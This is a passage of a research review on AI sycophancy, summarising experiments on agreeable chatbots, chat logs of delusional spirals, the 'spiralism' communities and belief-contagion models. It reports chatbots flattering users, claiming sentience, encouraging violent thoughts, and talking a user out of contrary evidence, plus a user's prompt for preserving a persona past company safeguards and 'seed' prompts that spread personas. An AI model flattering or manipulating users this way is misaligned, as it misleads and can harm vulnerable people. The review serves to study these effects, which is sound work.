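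*What Research Says About 'AI Sycophancy'* (Iyer, 2025) reports that the validating chatbot made attitudes 2.68 percentage points more extreme and 4.04 points more certain, while the questioning one made them 2.28 points less extreme. The ordinary chatbot did not make attitudes significantly more extreme, although the researchers had predicted it would.

Neither Rathje and colleagues nor Conlon and Schwardmann found that a standard chatbot makes people more extreme. Their results differ for chatbots instructed to agree, which made political attitudes more extreme in one study but left economic choices about as far apart as before in the other. The political effect was small, roughly a move from 80 to 83 on a 100-point scale after one brief conversation. It is unclear from these results whether a second conversation would add as much again or the effect would fade by the next day.

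The third experiment separated two things that agreeable chatbots do: praising the user's view and supplying facts in its favour. Chatbots that validated people left them more extreme than chatbots that disagreed only when the chatbots also presented facts. Praise did make the conversation more enjoyable. Conlon and Schwardmann similarly found that the share of supporting arguments predicted people's choices better than flattery did. A company that made its chatbot less gushing but didn't change which facts it chose would therefore fix the less important part of the problem. The factual but selective chatbot in the simulations of Chandra and colleagues is closer to what moves people than a chatbot that only compliments them.

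### Personal quarrels

Cheng and colleagues found much larger effects in three experiments on conflicts between people, with 2,405 participants. In two of them, participants imagined being the narrator of a quarrel posted on a Reddit forum, where readers had judged the narrator to be in the wrong. They then read a reply that either endorsed or criticised the narrator's behaviour. In the third, 800 people discussed a real quarrel of their own with a chatbot for eight rounds.

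In the live chats, people who talked to the endorsing chatbot rated themselves as more in the right than people who talked to the critical one, by about one point on a seven-point scale. In the imagined quarrels, the difference was 1.5 to 2 points. People who got endorsement were also less willing to apologise or put things right. When participants in the imagined quarrels wrote to the other person, 75% of those who had read criticism apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read endorsement.

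These experiments had no group without a chatbot and no group with a neutral one. Cheng and colleagues had tried neutral replies, but people often took them as approval. The results show that it matters a lot whether a chatbot endorses or criticises someone, but they cannot show how much difference the endorsing chatbot made compared with no chatbot, as in the case of the woman and her brother.

A later experiment suggests that the critical chatbot may explain much of the difference. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, had 1,099 people discuss conflicts with either a sycophantic chatbot or one that presented several perspectives without taking sides. The sycophantic chatbot did not make people blame the other person more or make them worse at taking that person's perspective. Blaming someone else differs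 from feeling in the right, so this is not a direct replication, but a strong effect of agreement alone should probably have affected both.

Chatbots that agreed with each of them would push the woman and her brother further apart, so even at full strength the effect on quarrels would not produce a false consensus.

### Confidence without discovery

The rule-discovery experiment in Batista and Griffiths's *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* is the closest test of the conversation loop that the modellers describe. In the paper's theory, a user who is trying to work out a rule names one possibility, chosen at random in proportion to how likely she thinks each one is. The chatbot gives her an example that fits that possibility, and she mistakes it for an independent example of the real rule.

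Averaged over the rules she might name, the examples she sees are exactly the ones she already expected to see. Her beliefs therefore do not change on average. If *h* is a possible rule, *d*₀ is what she knew before and *d*₁ is the new example, then

E[ *p*(*h* | *d*₀, *d*₁) ] = *p*(*h* | *d*₀)

Each user, however, grows more and more certain of one rule. Suppose that 1,000 users each start by giving three rules probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%. After enough rounds, almost all of them will be sure of one rule, with about 500 sure of the first, 300 of the second and 200 of the third, whichever rule is correct. The average belief in the population will not have changed.

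To test this, Batista and Griffiths gave 557 people the number sequence 2-4-6 and asked them to find the rule behind it. Most people guess something too narrow, such as "numbers that go up by two". The real rule was that all three numbers are even. Over three rounds, participants stated their guess, rated their confidence in it from 0 to 100, and received another sequence from a chatbot running GPT-5.1. For every condition in the table except the standard chatbot, Batista and Griffiths instructed the chatbot to give sequences that fit the real rule.

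| Sequences from the chatbot | Participants who found the rule | Average change in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Random even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 |
| Chosen to contradict the guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| Chosen to fit the guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| Standard chatbot, free to choose | 5.9% | +5.4 |

People did about as badly with the standard chatbot as with one instructed to confirm every guess. Those who saw random sequences instead found the rule five times as often, and most of those who did not find it learned that their guess was wrong. The standard chatbot raised confidence by only about five points, so its main harm was that it kept people from learning that their guesses were wrong.

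The comparison probably exaggerates the difference somewhat. In the random group, 16% of participants left without giving a final confidence rating, compared with 2% in the group whose guesses the chatbot confirmed. Those who left may have been doing worse than those who stayed. The experiment also had no group without a chatbot. Chance could explain the difference in discovery between sequences that fitted the guess and sequences that contradicted it.

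A standard chatbot hid the answer in this experiment but improved accuracy in Conlon and Schwardmann's, probably because of what users could get from it in each. Someone estimating a tax bill can ask the chatbot to work it out. In the rule game, the chatbot supplied examples, and the participant had to learn from its choice of examples. Many of the beliefs that worry people are more like the rule game. If a user suspects that her colleagues are plotting against her, the chatbot has only her account of them, so it has no information to offset its agreement.

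Conlon and Schwardmann compared an extra-sycophantic chatbot with a standard one. On tasks without a correct answer, the extra-sycophantic chatbot raised people's confidence by 0.20 standard deviations, and the standard one raised it by 0.13. On tasks with a correct answer, the extra-sycophantic chatbot reduced people's errors no more than the standard one did, and perhaps less.

### Whether users see through the flattery

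Conlon and Schwardmann explain convergence with a model in which users expect flattery and allow for it. Two users lean in opposite directions, and the distance between their starting views is *D*. The chatbot has some real information about the right answer, but it shifts its message by an amount *β* towards whatever each user already thinks. Each user subtracts the shift she expects, *b*, and then moves a fraction *w* of the way to the corrected message. The distance between them changes by

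*w* [ 2(*β* − *b*) − *D* ]

If users judge the shift correctly, *β* equals *b* and the distance shrinks by *wD*, because both users have moved towards the same information. On this account, a chatbot's usual level of sycophancy does no harm, however high, because people have learned to correct for it. Only unexpected flattery has an effect, which would explain why the extra instructions weakened convergence.

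However, the formula can produce convergence even when users do not expect flattery. Suppose two users are 10 points apart and each moves a fifth of the way to the chatbot's message. If the chatbot shifts its message 3 points towards each user's view and they correct for all of the shift, they end up 8 points apart. If they correct for none of it, they end up 9.2 points apart, still closer than before. Users who do not correct for the shift diverge only when it is more than half the distance between them. Convergence can therefore occur either because users see through flattery or because the flattery is mild.

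If people correct for flattery, a gradual increase in sycophancy would do little harm as they got used to it. But if they converge only because the flattery is mild, the increase would eventually drive them apart.

Some evidence supports the idea that people correct for an AI's agreeableness. Participants who used AI tools at least weekly converged more than others did. Among those who talked to the extra-sycophantic chatbot, people who used AI for personal advice still converged, while the estimate for everyone else leaned slightly towards divergence. But the experiment did not assign people's experience with AI, and those who like AI may differ from others in many ways.

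Other experiments make it doubtful that users knowingly correct for flattery. In studies by Rathje and colleagues, participants saw sycophantic chatbots as unbiased and disagreeable ones as highly biased. Cheng and colleagues told some people that a reply came from an AI and others that it came from a person. People trusted the AI less, but its endorsement influenced them just as much. Participants also often described sycophantic chatbots as objective or fair, and those who thought the adviser was more objective were influenced more.

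A more direct test, *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026), compared three kinds of label, including one that warned specifically about sycophancy, with no label. The labels changed how people saw the AI but not how much it influenced them. People may still give less weight to a chatbot's support without being able to say so, much as they learn to do with an overenthusiastic friend. But telling them about sycophancy does not seem to make them like the informed user in Chandra and colleagues' model.

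### How sycophantic current chatbots are

Batista and Griffiths cite two older tests with results in the 50% to 70% range that Chandra and colleagues took as realistic, but neither test measures quite the same thing that their simulations use.

SycEval, a test from 2025, had a simulated user dispute chatbots' answers to mathematical and medical questions. It found sycophancy, meaning that the chatbot gave way, in 58.2% of cases. As Iyer explains, that figure includes cases in which the chatbot gave up a wrong answer for a right one. It switched from a right answer to a wrong one in only 14.7% of cases. Another test found that statements such as "I believe the answer is X" led models to agree with wrong answers 63.7% of the time on average. The rate ranged from 46.6% to 95.1% across model families, so the average is a poor guide to any particular chatbot.

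More recently, Conlon and Schwardmann sent the opening messages from their experiment to 102 other models from 17 companies, including those behind the leading chatbots as of September 2026, such as GPT-5.6, Claude Fable 5.1 and Gemini 3.6 Flash. Each model received every task twice, from users with opposite leanings. All of them gave more arguments for the user's leaning than against it. About three quarters were less sycophantic than the standard chatbot in the experiment, and none was as sycophantic as the version with extra instructions. Sycophancy did not trend upward after 2024.

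Sending each task with both leanings separates sycophancy from general leniency better than comparing chatbots with people does. Cheng and colleagues' figure of 49%, which comes from comparing chatbots with people, appears to average gaps in percentage points across three sets of messages. Models endorsed the user's behaviour 48 points more often than people did on general advice questions, in 51% of the Reddit quarrels in which readers had blamed the narrator, and in 47% of cases in which the user described something harmful or dishonest. *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses* (2026) points out that such gaps may partly show that models make different moral judgments from people. A model that excused everyone's behaviour would look sycophantic on this measure even if it ignored who was asking. Conlon and Schwardmann's test would not count that model as sycophantic, because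 it would give the same arguments to users on both sides.

The share of supporting arguments roughly translates into π, the probability that a reply in Chandra and colleagues' model is sycophantic. In that model, an impartial reply supports the user half the time, averaged over users on both sides, and a sycophantic reply always supports the user if the chatbot can invent headlines. A share of 62% therefore corresponds to a π of about 0.24. If the chatbot can only choose among true headlines, even a sycophantic reply sometimes has to contradict the user, so the same share corresponds to a π of about 0.5.

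These values imply high tipping points. A user would have to be about 82% sure of a false claim before a chatbot that invented facts strengthened her belief on average, and about 92% sure if the chatbot kept to true facts. With the π of 0.5 that modellers borrowed, the tipping point for the chatbot that invented facts was only 60%. The translation assumes that all arguments are equally strong and independent, which real arguments are not. Still, it may also help explain the experiments. People with a mild leaning are well below the tipping point and should drift back, as they did in Conlon and Schwardmann's tasks, while someone already convinced of a discovery or a conspiracy may be above it.

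The experiment also gives a hint of how much more sycophancy it would take to move ordinary users further apart. In the standard chats, the gap was wider when a larger share of the chatbot's arguments favoured the user. If that trend continued in a straight line, the gap would return to its no-chat size when about 78% of the arguments favoured the user. This fits well with the result for the extra-sycophantic chatbot, which reached 77% and had almost no net effect. However, the trend is only a correlation, because what users say also affects which arguments they hear.

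All these figures describe short exchanges about ordinary decisions, but Anthropic's analysis found much more sycophancy in conversations about spirituality. Models may also agree more as a user's conversation history grows. Researchers at Penn State found that models mirrored a user's political views more when those views could be inferred from the conversation, which is easier after a month of chats than after one message.

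Test results also depend on how researchers access a model. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* compared ChatGPT's chat interface with the programming interface that most automated tests use, and found that GPT-4o's harmful behaviour was nearly twice as intense through the programming interface. In the chat interface, GPT-5 pushed back more than GPT-4o and was less sycophantic, though far from free of sycophancy. This improvement suggests that companies can reduce sycophancy when they try.

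### Whether users want more agreement

If people always preferred the more agreeable of two chatbots, competition and training on users' ratings would push sycophancy steadily upwards.

People prefer agreement to criticism. Cheng and colleagues found that people who talked to the endorsing chatbot trusted it more and were 13% more likely to say they would return to it than those who talked to the critical one. Rathje and colleagues found the same preference in conversations about politics. Ibrahim and colleagues let 500 people try a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging chatbot without labels, and 54.6% chose to continue with the sycophantic one. Their main reasons were that it had understood them best and was the easiest to talk to. People who chose the challenging chatbot were more likely to say it gave the most objective advice.

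But people don't seem to want more agreement than they already get. Conlon and Schwardmann's participants found the extra-sycophantic chatbot slightly less useful and enjoyable than the standard one, and were 1.5 percentage points less likely to ask for it again. They were over 5 points more likely to ask again for GPT-5.2 than for the older GPT-4o, so a better model attracted them more than a more sycophantic one did. These results are consistent if users like a moderate amount of agreement and current chatbots already provide about that much.

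I would not rely on this too heavily, because the 1.5-point difference is tiny and comes from three-minute chats about tasks a researcher chose. Early users seemed to like the GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew, and people may want more agreement about a painful break-up than about a stock fund.

Harm could also be concentrated if people used chatbots mainly for the decisions in which agreement misleads them most. Conlon and Schwardmann asked participants before each decision whether they wanted to use one of their chats on it. Participants asked for help mostly with complex tasks and tasks with a correct answer, and less often with moral ones. They were no more likely to ask for help with tasks in which the chatbot made choices converge less.

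### Heavy users and the limits of averages

The people in the reported cases of delusion used chatbots very differently from the participants in these experiments. In *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026) collected the chat logs of 19 people who said that a chatbot had harmed them psychologically. Many came from a support group, and some had appeared in news stories. The logs held 391,562 messages, an average of more than 20,000 per person, while a conversation in Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment had about nine.

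Moore and colleagues wrote descriptions of 28 kinds of behaviour and used an AI model to look for them in every message. The model's labels agreed with the researchers' about as well as the researchers agreed with each other. More than 80% of the chatbots' messages showed signs of sycophancy, and in 21.2% a chatbot misrepresented itself as sentient. Delusional thinking appeared in 15.5% of the users' messages. When users expressed violent thoughts, the chatbot encouraged them in a third of cases.

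Some users worked to keep the conversation going the way they wanted. One asked the chatbot for a message that would preserve its personality despite the company's safeguards, then pasted it into new conversations and kept refining it. Another tried to found a church, a rare sign in these cases of someone trying to pass a belief on to other people.

It isn't possible to tell from the logs how much of this the chatbots caused, because Moore and colleagues had no logs from comparable users who came to no harm, and they left out logs without signs of delusion. Claims of sentience and declarations of love were much more common in longer conversations, but they could be a reason people kept talking or a result of it. The 80% rate is also based on a broader definition of sycophancy than a count of arguments, so it doesn't mean these users' chatbots were unusually sycophantic.

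An average can easily miss people like these, because a chatbot can bring most people slightly closer together and still seriously harm a few. If one user in 1,000 moved five standard deviations further in the direction she already leaned and nobody else moved, the average gap between opposite-leaning users would widen by only 0.01 standard deviations. That is too small to detect in Conlon and Schwardmann's estimate, which has a statistical uncertainty of about 0.035, and a sample of 1,500 would include only one or two such people.

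Short experiments also miss effects that take weeks to develop. The best evidence on longer use comes from Ibrahim and colleagues, who followed 1,364 people for three weeks. Participants had one session every other day, discussing personal matters with a sycophantic, a neutral or a challenging chatbot, while a control group used none. Certainty after each session stayed flat or fell slightly over the three weeks. It was higher with the sycophantic chatbot than with the challenging one, but no higher than with the neutral one. For ordinary users, this is evidence against a conversation loop that builds up over weeks. It is weaker evidence about heavy users, because the chatbots had no memory of earlier chats and participants did not talk to them for hours at a time.

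People's feelings about others did change. Users of the sycophantic chatbot came to feel almost as well understood by it as by the people in their lives. They were slightly less satisfied with their real social interactions than users of the neutral chatbot (5.51 versus 5.70 on a seven-point scale), but they spent no less time with others. In a separate experiment with 592 people, those who had just discussed a problem with a sycophantic chatbot were more likely to feel they had talked about it enough. They also expected it to take more effort to make a friend or relative understand. Someone who feels this way may be less inclined to discuss the problem with a friend, which would keep the belief from spreading but would also prevent the friend from questioning it.

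## Whether beliefs shaped by AI pass from person to person

A belief that a chatbot has affirmed spreads only if the user tells someone, and that person believes it and tells others. If any one of these steps is unlikely, the belief is unlikely to spread, however likely the others are.

Suppose that each person who talks about a belief tells five people, one in five of them believes it, and half of the new believers talk about it too. Each talker then produces 5 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.5 new talkers. This number works like the amplification factor. If it is above one, the belief keeps spreading without further help from the chatbot. If it is below one, every chain eventually dies out, but word of mouth can still add a lot to the chatbot's reach. At 0.5, each user the chatbot prompts to talk leads to one more talker on average (0.5 + 0.25 + 0.125 and so on), which doubles the chatbot's reach, while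 at 0.9 its reach is ten times as large as it would be without word of mouth.

No experiment seems to have measured this number or tracked a belief affirmed by an agreeable chatbot as it passed from the user to a second person and then to a third. There is evidence on the separate steps, but most of it concerns AI that did something other than agree.

### From a changed belief to a post

*Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 3,996 people. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and discussed it with a chatbot instructed to argue either for or against it.

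The chatbots raised and lowered belief by about the same amount. With a version of GPT-4o that had its safeguards removed, belief in the theory rose by 13.7 points on a 100-point scale when the chatbot promoted it and fell by 12.1 points when the chatbot argued against it. The ordinary GPT-4o had nearly the same effects. Telling the model to use only accurate information made it less effective at promoting theories but not at debunking them. When it did argue for a theory under those instructions, it still had 64% of the ordinary model's effect, mostly by choosing suggestive facts.

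The fourth experiment, with 1,272 people and four newer models, looked at what people would say in public. Participants wrote a social media post about their theory before and after the conversation, and rated how likely they would be to share it. Nobody posted anything, because the researchers did not want to spread conspiracy theories. The table shows the results when the models were told to promote the theory.

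| Model told to promote the theory | Change in belief (points) | Change in share who would post in its favour (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | +8.8 |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | +8.5 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | +4.1 |
| GPT-5.2 | −14.0 | −20.8 |

None of the three increases in posting was statistically significant, although the first two came close. GPT-5.2 mostly argued against the theories instead of following its instructions.

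Debunking had a much larger effect on what people would post. Across the four models, the share of people who would post in favour of their theory fell by 23.9 percentage points, and the share who would post against it rose by 22.2. Claude, Gemini and Grok moved beliefs by similar amounts in both directions, so a larger change in belief does not explain the difference. Debunking also affected posting more among people whose beliefs had not moved in the direction the AI argued.

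Costello and colleagues suggest that people take more care before sharing something that may be false, since it could damage their reputation. If that is right, people will hold some false beliefs without passing them on. Still, among people who heard the case for a theory, those whose belief in it rose more also tended to become more willing to share it (a correlation of 0.41).

It is unclear how far these findings apply to agreeable chatbots. The AI in these experiments had instructions to persuade undecided people, while a sycophantic chatbot encourages people who already lean one way and may already be willing to say so. A public post also risks more of a person's reputation than a private remark to a family member. The experiments therefore give some reason to expect fewer conspiracy posts than the changes in belief would suggest, but they provide little evidence about private conversation.

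Deliberate persuasion also requires the subject to come up, and outside experiments it often doesn't. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, gave 3,160 people a general-purpose chatbot for everyday use. For eight weeks, one group's chatbot argued against their view of universal basic income, a regular payment from the government to everyone, whenever it could raise the subject naturally. After five weeks, the subject had come up for only a third of the group. The researchers then added an economics news story and topic suggestions to the platform, and the share rose to 60%. Attitudes moved by 0.034 standard deviations, compared with 0.36 after a single conversation in which a chatbot openly argued the point.

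Users bring up the subject themselves, so an agreeable chatbot does not have to introduce it. The obstacle that Velez and colleagues found should therefore matter less for sycophancy than for propaganda. But a chatbot that only responds to what users raise will mostly reach people who were already interested.

### Whether users tell anyone, and whether they are believed

Some users cite a chatbot's support to other people. One young adult interviewed for *I Talked to an AI Chatbot, So What's Next?* (2026) said he used ChatGPT's agreement to gain confidence before confronting someone, and would tell the other person that they could ask the chatbot too. That offer could easily backfire, since a sycophantic chatbot might side with the other person if they described the dispute in their own words.

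Others keep their conversations to themselves. *When Single-User-Oriented LLM-based Assistants Involve Others* (2026), a review of how personal assistants affect people besides the user, found that people who share an account sometimes delete their chat history or leave out sensitive details in case someone else looks. Heavy users may also have fewer people to tell. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025) found that people who spent more time with chatbots socialised less with other people. This is only a correlation, and Ibrahim and colleagues found no drop in socialising among users of a sycophantic chatbot over three weeks.

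Telling someone about a belief also doesn't necessarily convince them. FlowingData's *When AI chatbots affect real relationships* (2025) quotes a Rolling Stone interview with a teacher whose partner of seven years cried as he read ChatGPT's messages aloud to her. She thought the messages, which described him as a "spiral starchild", were insane.

A listener's doubts may not help the user much either if the user takes them back to the chatbot. In one of the chat logs that Moore and colleagues studied, a user who believed that a chatbot was sentient showed it contrary articles and accounts from people they knew. The chatbot dismissed them and persuaded the user that they were in danger for having discovered something others wanted to suppress.

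### Second-hand influence on doctors

The largest experiment on second-hand influence took place in a Chinese public hospital. In *Directional AI Advice*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) studied more than 10,000 outpatient visits and randomly gave some patients access to a chatbot before their appointments. The chatbot usually warned patients about the medicines it mentioned, but it recommended diagnostic tests without reservation in 94.5% of its comments on them. The trial gave the chatbot only to patients, so its advice had to reach doctors through them.

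Access to the chatbot reduced the share of visits that ended in a prescription by 4.6 percentage points, from 87%, and raised the share that included a test by 2.7 points, from 23%. Only 17% of the patients who had access used it. Chen and colleagues estimate that, among those who did, the chatbot reduced prescriptions by 27 points and increased testing by 16. The effects came mainly from doctors who said they were open to patients' input, and were largely absent among doctors who stressed their own authority.

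The trial also tested whether the doctors passed this influence on to other patients. The researchers had randomly selected some doctors to have no patients with access to the chatbot. Patients without access received similar treatment from these doctors and from doctors who also saw patients with access, so the chatbot's influence on doctors' decisions did not spread to their other patients. The differences between the two groups of doctors disappeared as soon as the experiment ended.

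I would not expect much more at this level of exposure. Half of the exposed doctors' patients had access to the chatbot and 17% of those used it, so only about one patient in twelve had talked to it before seeing the doctor. The trial also measured decisions rather than beliefs, and a doctor can leave out a prescription because a patient objects to it, without changing their own mind about the medicine. A friend with no strong opinion on the subject may be easier to convince than a doctor with years of training.

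### Group discussion after a private chat

A discussion among strangers with equal standing is closer to everyday conversation. In *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection*, Li, Qian and colleagues (2026) had 1,173 people, in groups of three, discuss a policy such as police use of live facial recognition. Beforehand, each participant spent seven minutes reflecting on the policy with a chatbot, writing down their thoughts alone, or watching an unrelated video. The researchers instructed the chatbot to stay neutral and ask questions.

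Before the discussion started, 30% of the people who talked to the chatbot had changed their rating of the policy, compared with 17% of those who watched the video. But the people who watched the video changed their ratings more during the discussion. Over the whole experiment, the average change was nearly the same, at 0.73 points on a seven-point scale in the chatbot groups and 0.79 in the video groups. The private chat seems to have brought forward changes of mind that the discussion would have produced anyway.

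It also improved the discussions, which scored 0.31 standard deviations higher on a standard quality measure than those in the video groups. The largest disagreement within each group shrank in all three conditions, by 0.56 points after the chatbot and 0.37 after the video. A chatbot that prepares people to listen to each other could lead a group to converge on good arguments or on a shared mistake.

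The experiment can't show whether one person's chat changed another person's mind, because everyone in a group had done the same exercise. A small change to the design would test this directly. In some groups, one member would first talk to an agreeable chatbot about the policy, and the researchers would compare the final views of the other two with those of people in groups where nobody had. No published study appears to have run this test with an agreeable chatbot, or to have followed the friends or household members of chatbot users to see whether their beliefs change.

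### Passing it on more than once

People can preserve a strategy that a machine discovered long after the machine is no longer involved. In *Propagation and preservation of AI-discovered problem-solving strategies in human culture* (Brinkmann, Eisenmann and colleagues, 2025), 1,155 people solved puzzles in which they moved through a network and collected points. People rarely think of the best strategy, which was to accept early losses to reach much larger rewards later.

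The researchers set up 30 populations, each with five generations of eight players. In half of them, three first-generation players were machines that had learned the best strategy. Players in later generations chose someone from the generation before, watched how they played, and demonstrated their own moves to the next generation. In 9 of the 15 populations that began with machines, people still used the strategy in the last generation. Only one of the 600 people in the populations without machines discovered it.

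This shows that the last step, in which the listener tells others, can work over several rounds. But the strategy had an advantage that false beliefs lack, because players could see the average score of everyone they might copy, and 87% of them copied the highest scorer. A parent who hears that a vaccine is dangerous has no such score to check and must rely on other cues, such as how confident the speaker sounds and how many other people agree, both of which an agreeable chatbot can affect.

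Retelling can also change a message. *Lost Before Translation* (2026) passed texts through 100 rounds of retelling by AI and found that they tended to lose both facts and expressions of uncertainty. Something similar may happen when people use chatbots to write up what they have heard, but in this study AI did all the retelling and people only read the texts at the end.

### Simple and complex contagion

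How a belief spreads depends heavily on how many people must endorse it before someone adopts it. In simple contagion, as with a virus, each exposure has the same independent chance of passing the belief on, so one can be enough. In complex contagion, people need endorsement from several sources.

Mønsted, Sapieżyński and colleagues (2017), in *Evidence of Complex Contagion of Information in Social Media*, wrote both as equations for the chance that someone passes on a message. For simple contagion, if each exposure works with probability *ρ*, the chance after *k* exposures is

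*P*(*k*) = 1 − (1 − *ρ*)^*k*

With *ρ* at 1%, the chance is 1% after one exposure, 2% after two and 4.9% after five. The chance is the same whether one person repeats the message five times or five people each say it once.

For complex contagion, the chance depends on *κ*, the number of different sources:

*P*(*κ*) = *ρ*ₗ + (*ρ*ₕ − *ρ*ₗ) / (1 + e^(−*w*(*κ* − *κ*₀)))

It stays near the low value *ρ*ₗ while there are few sources, rises around the threshold *κ*₀, and levels off at the high value *ρ*ₕ. The number *w* sets how sharp the rise is. Repeated messages from the same source have no additional effect.

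To find out which equation fits better, the researchers ran 39 automated Twitter accounts that passed for human and had about 25,000 followers in total. Many people followed several of the accounts. The accounts all promoted the same eight new hashtags, including one for flu shots and one for a rumour that the street artist Banksy was in San Francisco. The complex contagion equation fit the retweets better, whatever share of tweets the researchers assumed followers saw. The number of different accounts that posted a message mattered more than the number of times it appeared.

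Adopting a false belief is a much bigger commitment than retweeting a hashtag about push-ups, so it probably needs at least as much support. The result is also less certain than one from a fully randomised experiment, because people partly chose how many of the accounts to follow. Those who follow back every account may also retweet more readily.

*Complex Contagions* (2017), a review of the field, discusses the Twitter study alongside an earlier Facebook experiment, in which researchers reduced the number of positive or negative posts in people's feeds and this changed the emotional tone of what those people wrote. The Twitter study measured spread but not belief. The later experiment by Velez and colleagues put the AI in a chatbot that people used every day and measured the users' attitudes, but not those of the people around them. A field experiment on the sharing loop would have to measure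 both belief and spread.

### An illustration with two endorsements

If belief spreads by complex contagion, an agreeable chatbot might count as one of the sources. There is some evidence that people treat AI this way. In *When AI Gets Persuaded, Humans Follow* (2025), people who heard an argument alongside an AI agent were more persuaded if the agent accepted it, and their own acceptance rose noticeably when the agent did so. Conlon and Schwardmann's finding that participants' guesses about each other's choices converged also suggests that people took the chatbot's opinion as a sign of what others think.

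This illustration uses invented numbers. Tom tells Olga that the water from a new well is making people ill, which is false. Suppose people accept and pass on such a rumour once they have heard at least two more endorsements than objections, and that a chatbot's reply counts as much as a friend's.

| Olga's situation | Hears it from one friend | Hears it from two friends |
|---|---|---|
| Has no chatbot | Does not accept it | Accepts it |
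| Leans towards the rumour, asks an agreeable chatbot | Accepts it | Accepts it |
| Doubts the rumour, asks an agreeable chatbot | Does not accept it | Does not accept it |

If Olga leans towards believing the rumour, the chatbot provides the second endorsement, so she needs to hear it only from Tom. If she doubts it, the chatbot raises an objection, so she would have to hear it from three friends.

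Now suppose that each believer tells four people who hear the rumour from nobody else. Without chatbots, the rumour goes no further, because nobody gets a second endorsement. If everyone asks an agreeable chatbot and 30% of people lean towards the rumour, each believer produces 4 × 0.3 = 1.2 new believers, and the rumour spreads. If only 20% lean towards it, each believer produces 0.8 new believers, and the rumour dies out. It also dies out if 30% lean towards it but only a third of people ask a chatbot, since each believer produces 0.4 new ones.

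In a close-knit group where everyone hears the rumour from two friends, the chatbot has the opposite effect. It keeps the 70% who had doubts from accepting the rumour, which the whole group would otherwise accept. The same chatbot can therefore help a rumour spread between people with few friends in common and stop it from taking over a close-knit group. It does most to spread claims that many people already half believe. If nearly everyone finds a claim absurd, such as that the universe is false, the chatbot would mostly reinforce doubt.

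The example treats Tom and the chatbot as independent sources, but they may not be. If Tom believes the rumour because a chatbot affirmed it, and Olga then asks the same chatbot, she counts one source as two endorsements. The naive user in Chandra and colleagues' model makes a similar mistake when she treats each reply as new evidence, but Olga's mistake is harder to notice because one endorsement comes from a friend.

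### The "spiral" communities

The clearest documented case of people gathering around beliefs that chatbots had affirmed began in the spring of 2025, when users of Reddit and other sites started posting that their chatbots had "awakened". The posts shared a mystical vocabulary and often mentioned recursion and spirals. The software engineer Adele Lopez coined the name "spiralism", according to The Week's *Spiralism is the new cult AI users are falling into*. She looked through hundreds, perhaps thousands, of Reddit accounts and described her findings in CivAI's *Parasitic AI*.

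Some of it does look like spread from person to person. Users published "seeds", short prompts that bring out a similar persona in someone else's chatbot. Lopez found that in about 30% of cases the user had also started a project, such as an online forum, a manifesto or a campaign for AI rights. Some of the manifestos were explicitly written to end up in future models' training data, which would add a retraining loop.

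Most rumours fail when the people who hear them don't believe them. A seed can avoid this because the recipient only has to be curious enough to paste it into a chatbot, which then persuades them. Something similar happened to a person who commented on Lopez's earlier forum post, *The Rise of Parasitic AI*. They had heard that people were getting AIs to develop personas, wanted to study it, and fell into what they call an altered mental state that lasted from April to late June. Other people gave this commenter the idea to try it, but the conviction seems to have come from the chatbot.

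Most cases, however, seem to have started without a seed. Lopez writes that the behaviour usually appeared spontaneously, and that GPT-4o started the vast majority of cases. Gizmodo's *The Cult of the Chatbot Is Rising* describes users of different companies' chatbots encountering the same themes, and Anthropic has seen similar ones when its Claude models talk to each other. If chatbots tend towards these themes anyway, thousands of people could arrive at the same beliefs without having met. Spiralism would then be a set of similar but separate errors, and the communities would have formed afterwards, when people who already believed found one another. Those communities could still make the belief harder to give up, even if they recruited nobody.

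The timing partly supports this explanation. After OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o in August 2025, about half of the accounts Lopez was tracking stopped posting about spirals. If the members had mainly been convincing each other, losing one model should have mattered less. But the other half kept posting, and some users had learned to move their persona to another company's model, so the communities may have sustained part of the belief. Some users would presumably have lost interest anyway. The sycophantic update of late April 2025 cannot have started the phenomenon, which took off at the start of that month.

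A better test would be based on who was affected and when. If the belief spreads by contact, new cases should appear mostly among people who have recently seen a seed or a spiral post. If the chatbots produce it independently, cases should also appear among people with no such contact, and should rise and fall with changes to the models. *Persona Parasitology*, a follow-up on the same forum as Lopez's earlier post, includes a related criticism that accounts of these personas have mostly been descriptive, and raises the question of what the comparison with parasites predicts.

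The numbers are also small and uncertain. The discussion under Lopez's earlier post mentions 115 recorded cases on Reddit and a guess that the total was somewhere between about 2,000 and the tens of thousands. Even 20,000 people would have been one in 25,000 of ChatGPT's weekly users that spring. Because Lopez searched public posts, her cases leave out people who kept their beliefs private or told a friend who talked them out of it. We therefore can't use the 30% who started projects to estimate how often believers in general try to recruit others. AI also wrote many of the posts (one user joked that "We are being used as copy and paste bots"), so a post doesn't always show what the person who posted it believes.

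Social ties have also helped people out of such beliefs. Michigan Public reports that Etienne Brisson started the Human Line Project by searching Reddit for posts about similar experiences and writing to about 25 people in the first week. Around ten replied, and their stories included six deaths or hospitalisations. The group later moved to Discord, where believers in the spiral also gather. In the group's early days, members spent much of their time reading transcripts of chatbot conversations and learning how language models work.

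## Models of connected people who each consult an agreeable chatbot

Most of what researchers can say about whole groups comes from models, because nobody has tracked whether a belief affirmed by a chatbot spreads through a network of real people. A model can show what has to be true for a group to end up more wrong than its members would have been alone, but it can't show that such beliefs spread.

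### A chatbot that repeats the user's view

The simplest case is an illustration rather than a published model of chatbots. Take DeGroot averaging and give everyone a chatbot that returns their own current belief, whatever it is. Person *i* gives the chatbot a share *b*ᵢ of their weight and divides the rest as before:

*x*ᵢ(*t*+1) = *b*ᵢ *x*ᵢ(*t*) + (1 − *b*ᵢ) Σⱼ *T*ᵢⱼ *x*ⱼ(*t*)

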